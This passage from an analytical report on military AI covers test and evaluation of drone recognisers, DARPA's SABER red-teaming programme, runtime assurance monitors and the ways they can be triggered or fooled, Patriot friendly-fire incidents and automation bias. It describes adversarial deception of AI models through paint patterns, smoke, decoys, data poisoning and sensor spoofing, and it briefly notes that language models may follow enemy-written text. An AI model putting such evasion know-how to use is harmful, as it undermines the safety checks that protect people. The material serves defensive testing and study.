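| Hitting a vehicle on a heavily jammed front | A person chooses and AI finishes | The link often fails before impact | Deception of about half of all attacks |
| Hitting a vehicle where there is little jamming | A person | AI adds few hits and costs more | New jammers, or a shortage of trained pilots |
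| Hitting a vehicle in a town | A person, over a link that lasts until impact | A wrong hit does far more harm than a right one does good | Strong evidence that the software makes fewer such mistakes |
| Attacking trucks far behind the front | A person chooses and AI finishes | The link may not last, but a person can still check the target | A road with only military traffic, where AI might also choose |
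| Intercepting a Shahed | A person chooses and AI finishes | The target is fairly large, and guidance copes with jamming and pilot error | Too many Shaheds for operators to lock on to one by one |
| Ramming a small drone in the air | A person for now | Officials say the Bumblebee's software is not ready for production | Successful trials against drones that manoeuvre |
| Assaulting a defended position | A person, by remote control | This already removes the infantry from danger | Jamming that cuts off the robots |
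| Fighting another aircraft | A person decides when to fire, while AI may fly the aircraft | Software flies well, but its best results relied on information an enemy would hide | Repeated wins using only the aircraft's own sensors under jamming |

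## Can performance against an adapting enemy be verified before combat?

An army that wants a drone to succeed on 99 percent of its flights can calculate how many test flights it needs. Engineers have long used the same calculation for fuses, engines and radios. It works less well for military AI, because an enemy can choose the conditions in which the drone flies.

### How many trials a reliability claim needs

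If a drone's true reliability is R and its flights are independent, the chance that it completes n flights without a failure is Rⁿ. Testers usually want 95 percent confidence, which means that a drone with a reliability below R should have less than a 5 percent chance of passing. The number of flights they need, all without failure, is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(R)

This comes to 299 flights for a reliability of 99 percent and 2,995 for 99.9 percent. If one flight fails, showing 99 percent reliability takes 473 flights. A full test destroys a strike drone, so at the Hornet's price of about $4,600, showing 99.9 percent reliability would use up almost $14 million worth of drones.

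The formula assumes that the test flights are a random sample of the conditions in which troops will use the drone. An enemy can make that assumption false. Say a recogniser succeeds 95 percent of the time in 99 percent of conditions, but only 5 percent of the time in the rest, which all involve thin smoke. Its average success rate is

0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 94.1 percent

An enemy who puts a smoke generator on every truck reduces it to 5 percent.

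A test of 300 flights would include about three in thin smoke, with a 5 percent chance of including none. The recogniser would probably fail on all three. But it would also fail on about 15 of the other 297, so testers would notice the pattern only if they recorded the smoke and compared flights with and without it.

Testers cannot try every condition either. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), weather, terrain, clutter, threats and friendly forces could easily combine in billions to trillions of ways. Ten factors with ten settings each give ten billion combinations. Combinatorial testing uses a smaller set of trials in which every pair of settings appears at least once. For ten such factors, this takes at least 100 trials, which is manageable, but the trials can miss a fault that occurs only when three settings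 combine, such as smoke, low sun and a wet road.

Engineers can use physics to predict how an aircraft will handle at speeds they have not tested. Handling changes abruptly near the speed of sound and gradually at most other speeds, so a few test points can represent the speeds in between. Machine learning has no comparable theory. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), a model may fail at scattered points between successful tests, and conventional test plans tend to make it look more predictable than it is. The department considers comprehensive testing "no longer feasible" for many AI components and expects testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately.

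### Searching for the worst case

Testers look for the worst case by using each result to choose the next trial. If thin smoke lowers a recogniser's confidence from 0.9 to 0.6, they try thicker smoke, then smoke with low sun, and keep whichever change lowers it most. In a few dozen trials, this kind of search may find a failure that random testing would probably miss. If a condition occurs on one flight in 1,000, testers need 2,995 random flights for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. But the failure rate in such a search does not measure average reliability, because the testers were trying to make the system fail.

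If the search finds no flaws, the strength of that evidence depends on how hard the testers looked. Suppose a red team has a 10 percent chance of finding a particular flaw in each week of work. Over four weeks, it has a 34 percent chance of finding it. An enemy who studies a captured drone for 50 weeks at the same rate has a 99.5 percent chance. The enemy may also try methods the red team didn't think of, as the attackers who beat the repaired versions of KataGo did.

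Testers also have to guess what the enemy can do. The Department of Defense points out in its autonomy guidebook that hostile states conceal their plans, capabilities and tactics and mislead American observers. A red team that relies on intelligence about these states may therefore imitate capabilities and tactics they do not have.

Simulators make thousands of trials affordable and let testers simulate crashes without losing real drones. However, a machine-learning model can react to details people would not notice, so small errors in the timing or appearance of simulated sensor data may change its output. Testers can compare a simulator with live flights only under the conditions they have flown. The Department of Defense accepts that such comparisons cannot validate the simulator for conditions without live data if a model's behaviour changes abruptly. A simulated enemy is also limited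 to the behaviour its programmers gave it or allowed it to learn.

### What a mathematical guarantee covers

Formal verification proves that a system has a property instead of testing it on a sample of inputs. Engineers state the property mathematically, then use software to check that no permitted input can violate it. This works well for ordinary code. For example, engineers could prove that a drone's software never arms the warhead until a timer has run out, whatever commands it receives.

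Neural networks are harder to verify. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook describes a tool called Neurify that verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons, which is enough for some safety-critical uses but orders of magnitude smaller than a large language model. Even for a small network, engineers would have to define a plywood howitzer and a real one in terms of pixels to prove that a recogniser never mistakes the first for the second, and they use machine learning because they don't know how to write such definitions.

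Certified robustness promises less: small changes to a picture will not change the model's answer. One way to prove this is randomised smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the usual guarantee in 2019. The software makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each and takes the classifier's most common answer. No attacker can change that answer if the total change to the picture is smaller than

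r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The classifier gives its most common answer with probability at least p_A, and any other answer with probability at most p_B. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. The total change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every pixel.

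With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, take σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1:

r = 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.32

Now suppose a truck covers 10,000 pixels and a coat of paint changes each by 0.3. The total change is

√10,000 × 0.3 = 30

This is more than 90 times the guaranteed limit. Even the faint pattern that TNO laid over its video, which changed each pixel by up to 3 percent, could total about 3 over the same area, nearly ten times the limit.

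Engineers can extend the guarantee by adding stronger noise, but this makes the truck harder to recognise. The method is also slow. Classifying 1,000 noisy copies of every frame, at 30 frames a second, means 30,000 classifications a second, which would be difficult for a $100 guidance module.

A larger radius would not help against decoys, because the guarantee is only that similar pictures get the same answer, and that answer can be wrong. If the model mistakes a plywood howitzer for a real one, the guarantee means it will make the same mistake on similar pictures. Thick smoke is a different problem because it hides the truck, leaving the classifier nothing to recognise.

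### A simpler program that takes over

Engineers can limit what a model does when it fails, even if they cannot prove that it will work correctly. In runtime assurance, a monitor checks the system while it operates and hands control to a simpler, more dependable program if the system crosses set limits. Suppose a neural network is flying a drone at 100 km/h inside a permitted area, and the drone needs three seconds to turn round. It covers about 83 m in that time, so the monitor has to switch to the backup autopilot at least that far from the boundary. Engineers can test this rule, or even prove that it works, without knowing why the network flew towards the boundary.

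The monitor can also look for signs that the model may be unreliable on the current picture, for example by comparing the picture with the training data, or by altering it slightly and checking whether the answer changes. Such checks produce false alarms. If an enemy tries to deceive the software on 100 of 1,000 flights, and the monitor catches 80 of these attempts but also reacts to 5 percent of the other 900 flights, it interrupts 125 flights, 45 of them unnecessarily. The enemy could also trigger the monitor on purpose, for example by putting odd-looking stripes on a truck. If the stripes make every drone turn back, the truck survives even though the recogniser wasn't fooled.

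Limits work best on quantities that a drone can measure without relying on anything the enemy can manipulate. Time since launch qualifies, but satellite position does not because its signals can be spoofed. A monitor that uses the same camera as the recogniser may accept the same decoy. Some designs use a person as the backup, and the Department of Defense wants testers to check these for problems with attention, fatigue and response time. That person cannot intervene if the enemy jams the link.

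The handover of control between people and software needs its own tests. Before one flight test of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, a team of experts examined how this handover would work. The aircraft had already been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes, but the team found another 50 safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the test procedures, according to the Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook. One finding was that the manoeuvre meant to return control safely to a human might not be safe.

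### SABER, a red team for AI on the battlefield

DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme, announced in 2019, worked on theory, defences and ways to evaluate them. GARD researchers released Armory, a software platform for running repeatable attacks on models and their defences.

DARPA's newer programme, SABER, sends a red team to attack whole vehicles in the field. Its manager presented the plan to prospective contractors in a slide presentation, Bastian (2025), *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, and said that no earlier work had combined physical, AI, cyber and electronic attacks in the way operational red-teaming requires. For example, the red team might first jam a drone's control link so that the software has to fly the drone without an operator, then manipulate its sensor readings to send it the wrong way.

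Bastian lists eight points of attack, from where developers collect training data to the feed that sends pictures to the finished model. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he says work on AI security has been "overly focused on the model". An attack counts in SABER only if it affects the AI. Hacking a camera to corrupt the recogniser's pictures would count, but just cutting off a drone's communications would not.

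The programme has two exercises. In the ground exercise, an autonomous vehicle crosses increasingly difficult terrain to reach a goal, using sensors that may include cameras, lidar, radar and satellite navigation. The red team tries to cause errors in the vehicle's estimate of its position or of the ground ahead. The main measure is the vehicle's average speed. In the drone exercise, a small rotary-wing aircraft, relying mainly on cameras, flies reconnaissance or strike missions without direct human control. The main measure is how often it completes the mission.

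Each exercise lasts nine months, with experiments at the end of months one, three, six and nine. Each experiment takes at least seven days, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). The red team will receive different amounts of information about the vehicles, from white-box access to almost none, so the results should show how much an enemy gains from a captured model. The team must consider several sensors at once and will test attacks on training data. DARPA also plans to examine how stealthy the attacks are, which matters because a crew that notices an attack can respond.

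The programme scores the red team's effectiveness as

R = 1 / (θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C)

This R is unrelated to reliability. P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its performance without one, so a lower P means a more damaging attack. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, rescaled so that different attacks are comparable. The three θ values are the weights given to these factors, and they add up to 1.

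Suppose an unmolested vehicle averages 20 km/h and the red team slows it to 12 km/h, so P is 0.6. With T at 0.5, C at 0.4, and weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25:

R = 1 / (0.30 + 0.125 + 0.10) ≈ 1.90

If a better attack slows the vehicle to 8 km/h for the same time and cost, P falls to 0.4 and R rises 24 percent, to about 2.35. That would meet the third experiment's target of a 20 percent rise over the baseline, but not the fourth's target of 40 percent.

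The team could also keep the original attack and halve the time and cost of preparing it. R would then rise to about 2.42, even though the vehicle would still be travelling at 12 km/h. The higher score is reasonable if the aim is to measure how useful an attack would be to an enemy, since cheaper and quicker attacks are easier to repeat. But a commander who wants to know whether the vehicle will arrive needs P on its own, so R should not replace its components.

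The definitions also need some tidying. For the drone exercise, the slides measure performance under attack by the mission failure rate. If attacks cut a drone's success rate from 80 to 20 percent, dividing the new failure rate by the old success rate gives a P of 1, which suggests no damage. Dividing the new success rate by the old one gives 0.25, which fits the general definition. The slides also describe 1/R as a stand-in for security risk, but 1/R falls as attacks become more effective, so it makes more sense as a measure of how well the vehicle resists them.

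DARPA limits SABER's exercises to relatively small models that classify or detect things, and excludes large language models. The programme does not include improving the vehicles' defences, though the red team will give the vehicles' developers feedback. DARPA expects the vehicles to operate independently of one another, so the exercises may reveal little about attacks on swarms.

DARPA planned a 24-month programme and assumed it would begin in early November 2025. With four months of preparation, the ground exercise would end around December 2026 and the drone exercise around September 2027. Participants need a Secret clearance, and DARPA has to approve anything they publish. Secrecy keeps an enemy from learning which attacks work, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check a claim that a vehicle withstood the attacks.

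### What the Pentagon requires of testers

A 2023 study by the US National Academies, *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems for the Department of the Air Force*, found that the Air Force did not yet have a standard, repeatable process for testing AI-enabled systems. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) then set common rules for operational tests across the Pentagon. Its section on survivability requires tests to include attacks by data poisoning, evasion, extraction and interrogation (querying a model to obtain information).

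The manual also requires testers to withhold one set of test data from developers, who could otherwise adjust a model until it did well on that set. Even a hidden set becomes less informative if developers keep submitting new versions and learning the scores. Suppose they submit 20 versions that all have a true success rate of 90 percent, and each is tested in 300 independent trials. Luck alone will typically give the best version a score of about 93 percent. The department expects the hidden set to grow over time, which helps if testers add new material faster than developers can learn what is in the old.

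The manual's 2024 text does not cover reinforcement learning or generative AI, which are to be added once test procedures mature. A program trained like Heron's simulated fighter pilot would therefore fall outside the manual, even though it makes high-speed decisions against an opponent.

Retraining is another difficulty, because the model that passed the test is no longer the one in use. Training involves chance, so engineers can get different models from the same data. Under Department of Defense rules, test plans must state when and how often engineers retrain a model and what testing follows. That testing includes regression tests, which repeat earlier trials to check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. Testers also have to re-evaluate the system in service as its sensors, data and threats change.

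According to the Department of Defense's AI guidebook, a major change may also mean validating the data and model again, and programmes should plan for recertification under Directive 3000.09. Programmes need to keep test teams and equipment that they might once have given up after fielding a system, which is difficult after the cuts to the Pentagon's test office.

Full retesting can't keep up with frequent updates. At 20 flights a day, 299 flights take 15 days. If engineers release a new version every week, each one is out of date before its test ends. A more practical approach is to run a quick set of regression tests and known attacks on every version, and to repeat the long test when engineers change something important. Deciding what is important takes judgement, since a small change to a model's training can have unexpected effects.

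The Department of Defense acknowledges that any test result for a system that keeps learning in service is only a "snapshot". Complete testing before fielding is often impossible for other autonomous systems too, because many serious failures are so rare. The department's autonomy guidebook therefore recommends monitoring fielded systems and sending red teams to attack them. This guidance supports part of the case for repairing weaknesses in use. But monitoring and red teaming need people and money after fielding, so the guidance doesn't support testing less to save money.

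### What a test can certify

Before combat, testers can establish that a particular version of a system withstood particular attacks from an attacker with limited knowledge and money. They can also set a date by which someone has to test again. A certificate for a hypothetical truck recogniser might contain these terms:

| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Result | Finds at least 90 percent of trucks, with 95 percent confidence, under each attack |
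| Attacks tested | Stripes, swirls, netting, mud, thin smoke and a printed roof pattern |
| Attacker | Has no copy of the model, $1,000 and four weeks to prepare |
| Conditions | Daylight, dry roads, 200 to 1,000 m |
| Version | The exact software and model tested |
| Expiry | Three months after the test |

The result requires 29 flights without a miss for each attack, or 174 altogether, according to the formula for reliability testing. Such a strict test would reject many good systems. A recogniser that finds 98 percent of trucks has only a 3 percent chance of completing all 174 flights without a miss. Testers could keep the same confidence and allow two misses in 61 flights for each attack, but they would need 366 flights, and the same recogniser would still have only a 45 percent chance of passing. An army therefore has to pay for more trials, accept a lower standard or certify fewer attacks.

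Some attacks are expensive to develop but cheap to copy. If an enemy spends $200,000 developing a pattern and paints it on 5,000 trucks, the research costs $40 a truck. A test that limits the attacker's budget to $1,000 would not show how the system performs against that enemy. Testers should therefore report the cost of the whole attack and the number of vehicles it could protect, as well as the cost of treating one truck.

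The expiry date should depend on how quickly the enemy changes its methods. Three months matches Patt's figure for how long a radio stays usable in Ukraine. A ship's defence against fast missiles might justify a longer period. The certificate should lapse at once if the enemy captures a drone and can read its model, because the test assumed the attacker had no copy of the model.

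## Do operators trust a system only once it is secure?

Experience with highly automated systems mostly contradicts the claim, often made by supporters of proving security before fielding, that troops will not trust a weapon until engineers have hardened it. In 2003 American air-defence crews trusted a system whose errors testers had already seen, and it killed three friendly airmen. F-16 pilots later came to trust software that can take control of their aircraft, for reasons that had little to do with hacking.

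### What else trust could depend on

Most operators cannot judge security for themselves. A drone pilot cannot inspect the recognition model, and armies tend to keep red-team reports secret. But the pilot can see whether the drone hits its target and hear what other units think of it. The pilot may also be under orders to use the drone, or have no better weapon.

If trust depends on security, it should fall when testers find a weakness and recover when engineers fix it. If it depends on visible results, it should change only after operators see the system fail. Operators who are obeying orders or have no alternative may use a system every day without trusting it, so Ukraine's heavy use of AI-guided drones is weak evidence of trust. Mex, the pilot who said he could not have hit a tank 20 km away without guidance, had a reason to use guidance even if he doubted it.

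People can also trust one quality of a system and doubt another. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) draws on research by Malle and Ullman, who found that people who ask whether they can trust something may be asking whether it is reliable, capable, sincere or ethical. A regular army might trust a highly lethal drone that peacekeepers would not, because their missions differ. Security is not one of the four qualities, and a system can seem reliable and capable for years before an enemy attacks it.

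### The loss of a British Tornado

The Patriot is an American air-defence system with a radar, a control trailer and truck-mounted launchers. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if a person authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it, as explained in *Patriot Wars* (2017) by Hawley, a US Army psychologist who has worked on the system for more than 35 years. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units had to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft but could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

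On the night of 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery began to track it. The Patriot crew's display showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired, and the missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

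The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because of its flight path and its failure to reply. The classification criteria covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world, and the British inquiry thought they should have been much narrower, to match the missiles Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure, that its crew did not know about. The Patriot battery could not try a simpler, unencrypted code because nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew could reach headquarters only through another battery's radio and knew little about other air traffic.

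The army had trained the crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. The inquiry found that they had about a minute to decide, and that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited, because its flight path was changing. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time at less than ten seconds. The two times may be measured from different moments, but the difference matters because a crew with less than ten seconds could hardly have questioned the display. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had acted in "perceived self-defense".

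### A Navy jet and a false missile track

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so batteries put their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status.

On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, which Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The officer directing the battle at battalion level ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the supposed missile, its seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

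Central Command found instead that a battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile, according to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The battery reported the missile to the command centre, which made the same mistake, and seconds later another battery did too. Each report made the operators more confident, and the centre ordered two missiles launched. The two accounts agree that the operators believed in a missile that was not there, but disagree about whether the radar track was the jet or a phantom and whether anyone meant to fire.

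Nobody had hacked or deceived the Patriot. However, an enemy who could create such a track deliberately would have benefited from the same belief.

### Why rare threats produce mostly false alarms

Whether a crew should believe an alarm depends on how much harmless traffic surrounds the threat. In an invented example, one radar track in 1,000 is a hostile missile. The software recognises 99 percent of missiles and misreads 0.5 percent of other tracks as missiles. Out of 100,000 tracks it produces

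real alarms: 100 × 0.99 = 99

false alarms: 99,900 × 0.005 ≈ 500

share of alarms that are real: 99 / (99 + 500) ≈ 17 percent

The software classifies more than 99 percent of tracks correctly, but five of every six alarms are false. For 90 percent of alarms to be real, it would have to misclassify only about one harmless track in 9,000, an error rate about 45 times lower than its current one.

The real imbalance between friendly aircraft and enemy missiles in Iraq was greater. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine ballistic missile engagements and about 41,000 coalition aircraft flights, a ratio of more than 4,000 to 1. It estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot units in the field could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to happen somewhere.

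The Patriot made far fewer mistakes than the software in the example, but its record depended on the kind of alarm. American units fired in 11 engagements. Ten were against supposed ballistic missiles, and nine of those targets were real missiles. The only engagement against a supposed anti-radiation missile destroyed the Tornado. One case proves little by itself, but it fits the British finding that the criteria for that alarm were too broad. A crew could have had good reason to trust a ballistic missile alarm and doubt an anti-radiation missile alarm.

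A second opinion helps only if it is independent. In the invented example, the odds that an alarm is real are

after one alarm: (1 / 999) × (0.99 / 0.005) ≈ 0.2

after a second, independent alarm: 0.2 × (0.99 / 0.005) ≈ 39

Odds of 39 to 1 mean a probability of about 97.5 percent. But if both radars make the same mistake for the same reason, the second alarm adds no evidence and the probability stays at 17 percent. According to Central Command's account, the operators who shot down the F/A-18 mistook related errors for independent confirmation. An enemy who can feed several radars the same false signal could cause that mistake deliberately.

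### Where the crews' trust came from

Operational tests had shown that the Patriot could misclassify aircraft and missiles. According to Hawley's 2007 study, developers did not fully fix the problem, and crew training did not cover it. The Army had become confident in the system after its apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and then shortened training and used less experienced crews.

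Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre and asked for the study, was worried about an "absolute trust in automation". Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for unwarranted reliance on a machine's advice. Hawley found it in the Patriot crews but put much of the blame on the people who had designed the system and trained its operators. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army also said in a briefing that year that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of friendly aircraft had weakened.

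The crews' trust thus came from past results, training and the culture of their branch. Testers knew of a serious weakness, but this did not reduce the crews' trust. The weakness was a problem of ordinary reliability, which crews have some chance of noticing in exercises. They are even less likely to notice a security flaw that no enemy has used yet.

A more recent case shows how hard it is for operators to adjust their trust when equipment degrades. In December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea during a Houthi attack and narrowly missed another. Both crew members of the downed jet ejected and survived. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's IFF equipment would have identified the jets, but it was not working and the sailors on watch did not know. The Navy's investigation also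 blamed poor coordination, a faulty data link and the captain's decision to fire. An enemy who disabled such equipment without setting off a warning could leave a crew similarly unaware of the failure.

### A system that F-16 pilots accepted

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulls an aircraft up when it is about to fly into the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The laboratory says that such crashes cause 75 percent of deaths in F-16s and that the system can prevent 98 percent of them. These figures imply that it could prevent nearly three-quarters of F-16 deaths, but they are estimates by the organisation that developed the system.

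The software runs in the background without action from the pilot, who can override it, according to the trade site Defence Blog. Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, describes how the software rescued a student pilot who had lost control of an F-16. It began the recovery at about 2,700 m, with the jet travelling at roughly 1,200 km/h. The jet had fully recovered less than 30 seconds after the pilot lost control.

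Much of the system's appeal comes from how late it intervenes, which gives pilots time to pull up themselves. Crashes are rare, so a system that intervened early would mostly interrupt pilots who were about to pull up anyway. Suppose a pilot practising low-level attacks always pulls up three seconds before the last safe moment. Software that took control five seconds before that moment would spoil every attack, a problem it would avoid by waiting until the last second.

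Test pilots' accounts support this explanation. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons et al., 2016) found that the pilots' trust depended on several factors, including the absence of nuisance activations, recovery manoeuvres that resembled what a pilot would do, and training that demonstrated the system's reliability. Fighter Sweep's writer interviewed several current and former F-16 pilots and had yet to meet one who disliked the system. Those interviews were informal and may have missed sceptics.

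Reliability also mattered. Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 test flights without a failure. If these were independent trials, they would show with 95 percent confidence that the system works at least 99.8 percent of the time in the conditions tested. The Air Force had installed the system on more than 600 F-16s by 2016, and Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows that it was still in service in March 2026.

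Auto GCAS has an easier job than the Patriot because it doesn't have to identify aircraft that may be disguised. An unnecessary pull-up also usually does less harm than a missile fired at a friendly aircraft. But software of this kind needs correct data about the terrain and the aircraft's position, which an enemy might try to corrupt. Pilots' approval is not evidence that such an attack would fail, because they have judged the system by how it behaves when nobody is attacking it.

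### What experiments add

The largest relevant experiment tested civilians. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task, with advice from either a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The difficulty of the task and the description of the AI also affected people's choices.

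A short course on AI might therefore make soldiers trust it too much, if it teaches them what the software can do but not how it fails. The effect of the description also suggests that operators respond to what their army says about a system, true or not. Still, the participants were at no risk and could not kill anyone by mistake, so the results show the direction of these effects more reliably than their size in combat.

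Lushenko found a link between service members' trust and regulatory oversight, which gives the claim some support. But a system can be approved without being secure, and what people say in a survey may differ from what they do at a radar screen. Researchers could test the claim better by secretly deceiving the software during an exercise, then measuring how quickly operators stopped relying on it and whether they started again after a repair. There seems to be little public evidence of this kind from soldiers using real weapons.

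### How overtrust helps a deceiver

To deceive a supervised weapon, an enemy has to get past both the software and the person watching it. In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) of the US Army War College describes how good software can make that person a less effective check. People pay less attention to a machine that is nearly always right, and they lose skills they no longer practise. Pfaff cites Zerilli and colleagues' argument that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable.

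Whether this holds depends on how far attention falls. If the software is wrong in a share e of cases and the operator catches a share c of its errors, the share that gets through is

e × (1 − c)

The table compares two hypothetical systems. Operators of the less reliable one are used to errors and catch 80 percent of them, while operators of the more reliable one catch only 10 percent. An enemy then finds a trick that makes either system wrong 30 percent of the time.

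| System | Software errors, normally | Errors that get through, normally | Errors that get through during deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reliable, attentive operators | 10 percent | 2 percent | 6 percent |
| More reliable, trusting operators | 1 percent | 0.9 percent | 27 percent |

In normal use the more reliable system is still better, so the argument by Zerilli and colleagues does not hold there. When an enemy deceives it, though, it lets through more than four times as many errors. The operators would probably become more careful once they noticed, but an enemy can save the deception for a battle that will be over before they notice. The more reliable system would also do better in ordinary tests, because nobody is trying to deceive it.

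Pfaff argues that reliability alone is not enough reason to trust software that makes plans or predicts what an enemy will do. A plan can fail even though it was the best one available, or succeed by luck, so its outcome does not show whether the commander was right to rely on it. His argument concerns networks such as Next Generation Command and Control, whose early prototype an Army memo called very high risk. He would instead base trust on "cognitive fit", meaning whether people and software together form an accurate picture of the situation, explain it sensibly and correct themselves as it changes.

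He accepts reliability as a standard for software that classifies objects, such as enemy vehicles, because an operator can in principle check the answer and engineers can retrain the model. He seems to concede too much, because the Patriot's software also classified objects and its crews had little time or information to check the results. His alternative is hard to apply because he offers no numerical test of fit. It also relies on feedback, which an enemy may also falsify. But it is sensible to judge people and software together for any weapon, because an enemy can succeed by deceiving either.

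### How one failure can sideline a useful weapon

The Patriot's errors also led people outside its crews to trust it too little. After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, forbade them to fire without specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the order in effect took the Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that the Patriot needed to stop. Before the order, the system had engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight confirmed successes and one probable.

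Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* reports that aircrew did their best to stay away from U.S. Army missile batteries. An American F-16 pilot fired on one after mistaking it for an enemy missile site, according to the Defense Science Board.

News of failures travels further than news of routine successes. Suppose 50 units each use a weapon 20 times and it works 99 percent of the time. About ten of the 1,000 uses will fail, spread over about nine units. The other 41 units will have had no failures, but they may hear about all ten and few of the 990 successes. A unit that then stops using the weapon also stops collecting the evidence that could restore its trust. An enemy might exploit this by staging one spectacular failure, or by setting off false alarms until a crew switches the system off.

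Distrust can be reasonable when a failure reveals a flaw that every copy of the system shares. Operators then need to know what happened and whether the repair worked. After 2003, the Army added checks before a Patriot launch and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. But it did not make training much longer, and in a later operational test of new software, errors like those in Iraq were still "all-too-frequent". In 2017 Hawley wrote that the Air Force still controlled permission to fire.

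### Behaviour and advice

Operators don't generally wait for a system to be secure before they trust it. Patriot crews trusted a system with known faults, and F-16 pilots accepted Auto GCAS because of how it flew. Trust seems to depend most on visible results, training and what the organisation tells its people. Security affects trust mainly when an attack causes a failure that operators can see, or when they take official approval as a sign that somebody has checked the system's security.

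The sentence makes more sense as advice to armies. Operators may trust a system too early, so their trust can't be used to judge whether it is secure. Someone else has to look for weaknesses before the system is fielded and tell crews what they find. The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot crews to have more control over the system's main actions, and Hawley thinks crews should build trust gradually, learning through experience when the system needs closer checking. For a drone crew, that would mean practising against decoys and jamming, and seeing a clear warning when a sensor fails.

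Hardening alone could worsen overtrust if commanders present it as a guarantee. A crew told only that its recogniser passed a security test may look less carefully at a plywood howitzer than a crew that also knows which decoys fooled the recogniser.

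## Do general-purpose models change the answer?

A recogniser that mistakes a plywood howitzer for a real one cannot take into account that no tracks lead to it. A general-purpose model might, because its training covers far more than howitzers. Armed forces already use such models to analyse intelligence and prepare targets. The most capable models, though, are still too slow and too heavy for small drones. Any language model an army uses may also mistake text written by the enemy for instructions.

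### Speed and weight on a small drone

Narrow models suit drones because they are fast. Scaleout, a Swedish company that makes AI software for drones, aims to process each picture in 30 ms or less, using a small YOLO detector on an Nvidia Jetson board. A drone flying at 20 m/s moves 60 cm in that time.

Generative models, which write an answer instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels, take much longer. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026) timed several on the kind of computer board a drone could carry. The fastest took about four seconds per decision, and another took about 17. *Cloud, Edge, or Split?* (2026) measured a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and answers in text. When the drone shared the work with a remote computer, the model needed about 2.1 seconds of computing, not counting the time to send data. That was 24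 percent less than on the drone alone, which implies about 2.75 seconds there.

| Model | Time per answer | Distance flown at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow detector (Scaleout's target) | 0.03 seconds | 0.8 m |
| Vision-language model, entirely on the drone | 2.75 seconds | 76 m |
| Fastest generative decision model | 4 seconds | 111 m |
| Slower generative decision model | 17 seconds | 472 m |

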